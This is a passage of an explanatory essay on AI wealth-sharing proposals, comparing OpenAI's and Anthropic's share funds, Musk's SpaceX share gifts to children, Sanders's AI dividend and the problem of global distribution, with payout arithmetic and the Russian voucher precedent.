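OpenAI has good reasons to want the government as a partner. In April, Sharon Goldman reported in Fortune that critics called the company's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism" (*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, 2026). Artvoice read OpenAI's later offer of 5% as a signal that it wanted Washington to be "a partner, not a regulator". If the offer led to lighter rules, those might be worth more to OpenAI than the $62.5 billion in shares it gave up.

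OpenAI's motives are a reason to examine the fund's terms closely, but they don't make it a bad idea. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* recommends treating OpenAI's proposals with skepticism but finds a solid foundation of redistributive ideas in them. OpenAI has only asked for a conversation so far, but a law that set the size of the stake and the payout rules would work the same way whatever the company's motives were.

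The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, shows why payout rules matter. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants equaled about 0.02% of those holdings. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI completed its restructuring only in October 2025 and a private company's shares are hard to sell. But a public fund without a payout rule could own a fortune for years without helping anybody.

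In October 2026, Anthropic made its own offer in *Investing in the public benefit*. The company will put 5% of its shares into a new fund if stockholders agree, and its board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might donate to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who have lost out because of AI. But Anthropic will own the fund, so the public will have no right to the money and no say in how Anthropic spends it. Weeks's general criticism of private schemes applies here, since people who live on a company's generosity depend on that company.

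### Can people buy the shares themselves?

Musk told Beddoes that the public could share in his companies' success by buying SpaceX shares. Ordinary investors couldn't do that until SpaceX listed in June 2026, after early private investors had already made most of the gains. The bigger problem is that people need savings to buy shares. Someone who lives from one pay packet to the next has little to invest, and would have even less after losing their job to a robot.

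Musk responded to Anthropic's fund by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. He then promised one SpaceX share to every child in America, and in November SpaceX offered to add a second. Together the shares are worth about $18 billion, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child*. They will go into Trump Accounts, which are tax-advantaged investment accounts for American children. Families can't sell the shares for five years, and the one from Musk won't arrive until after mid-June 2027, according to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account*.

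At $127 a share, each child gets $254. If SpaceX's price rose tenfold, the shares would be worth $2,540, a welcome gift but far from a high income. Adults get nothing, and the shares will barely affect who runs SpaceX, since Musk has more than 80% of the votes.

Giving shares directly to people, as Musk suggests, has an advantage over a fund because no politician or company manages the money. The disadvantage is that people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many poor people sold their vouchers cheaply for cash, and a few businessmen came to own much of Russian industry, though later rigged sales also contributed. A sale ban like the one on the SpaceX gift only delays such sales. Altman's 2021 plan would have handled this problem better, because people who sold one year's shares would have received more the next year.

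### Should a fund own only AI companies?

Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. The objection applies more strongly to Sanders's fund, which would own shares only in AI companies. If those companies lost value, a fund that owned half their shares would bear half the loss, although Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the dividend would still lose income.

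AI shares might still be useful insurance. An accountant who fears that AI will take her job would like to own something that becomes valuable if it does. If AI disappoints, the shares fall but she probably keeps her job.

The insurance could fail if AI took her job without making AI companies rich. Competition from free models might lower their profits, so that most of the gains went to chip makers, landowners or the businesses that no longer needed accountants. A fund that holds many kinds of assets, as OpenAI proposes, is therefore better than one that holds only AI companies. Ideally the fund would include land, since land may gain the most value as other people become more productive.

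### What would everyone else get?

An American fund would pay nothing to the roughly 96% of people who live elsewhere, even if AI took their jobs too. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that solutions "must ultimately be global", but its fund would pay American citizens. A critic of Altman's earlier plan argued on HackerNoon that a domestic scheme would encourage companies to move abroad, and that only a global trust would work.

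Companies might find it harder to leave than this suggests, because the United States could tax them for access to American customers wherever they were based. A global trust would avoid the problem, but no world government exists to create one, and the countries with the most valuable AI companies would have the most to lose.

Sharing the money worldwide would also leave much less for each person. If the $350 billion a year that Sanders expects went to everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $43 a year, which is two weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

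Other countries can also buy AI shares, as Norway already does. South Korea has large AI businesses, and a senior presidential official has suggested a "citizen dividend" from the chip makers' unusually high profits. Most poor countries have neither spare savings nor AI companies to tax. Of Altman's proposals, only universal basic wealth would have included their citizens. He has never explained who would make the owners of computing power hand it over.
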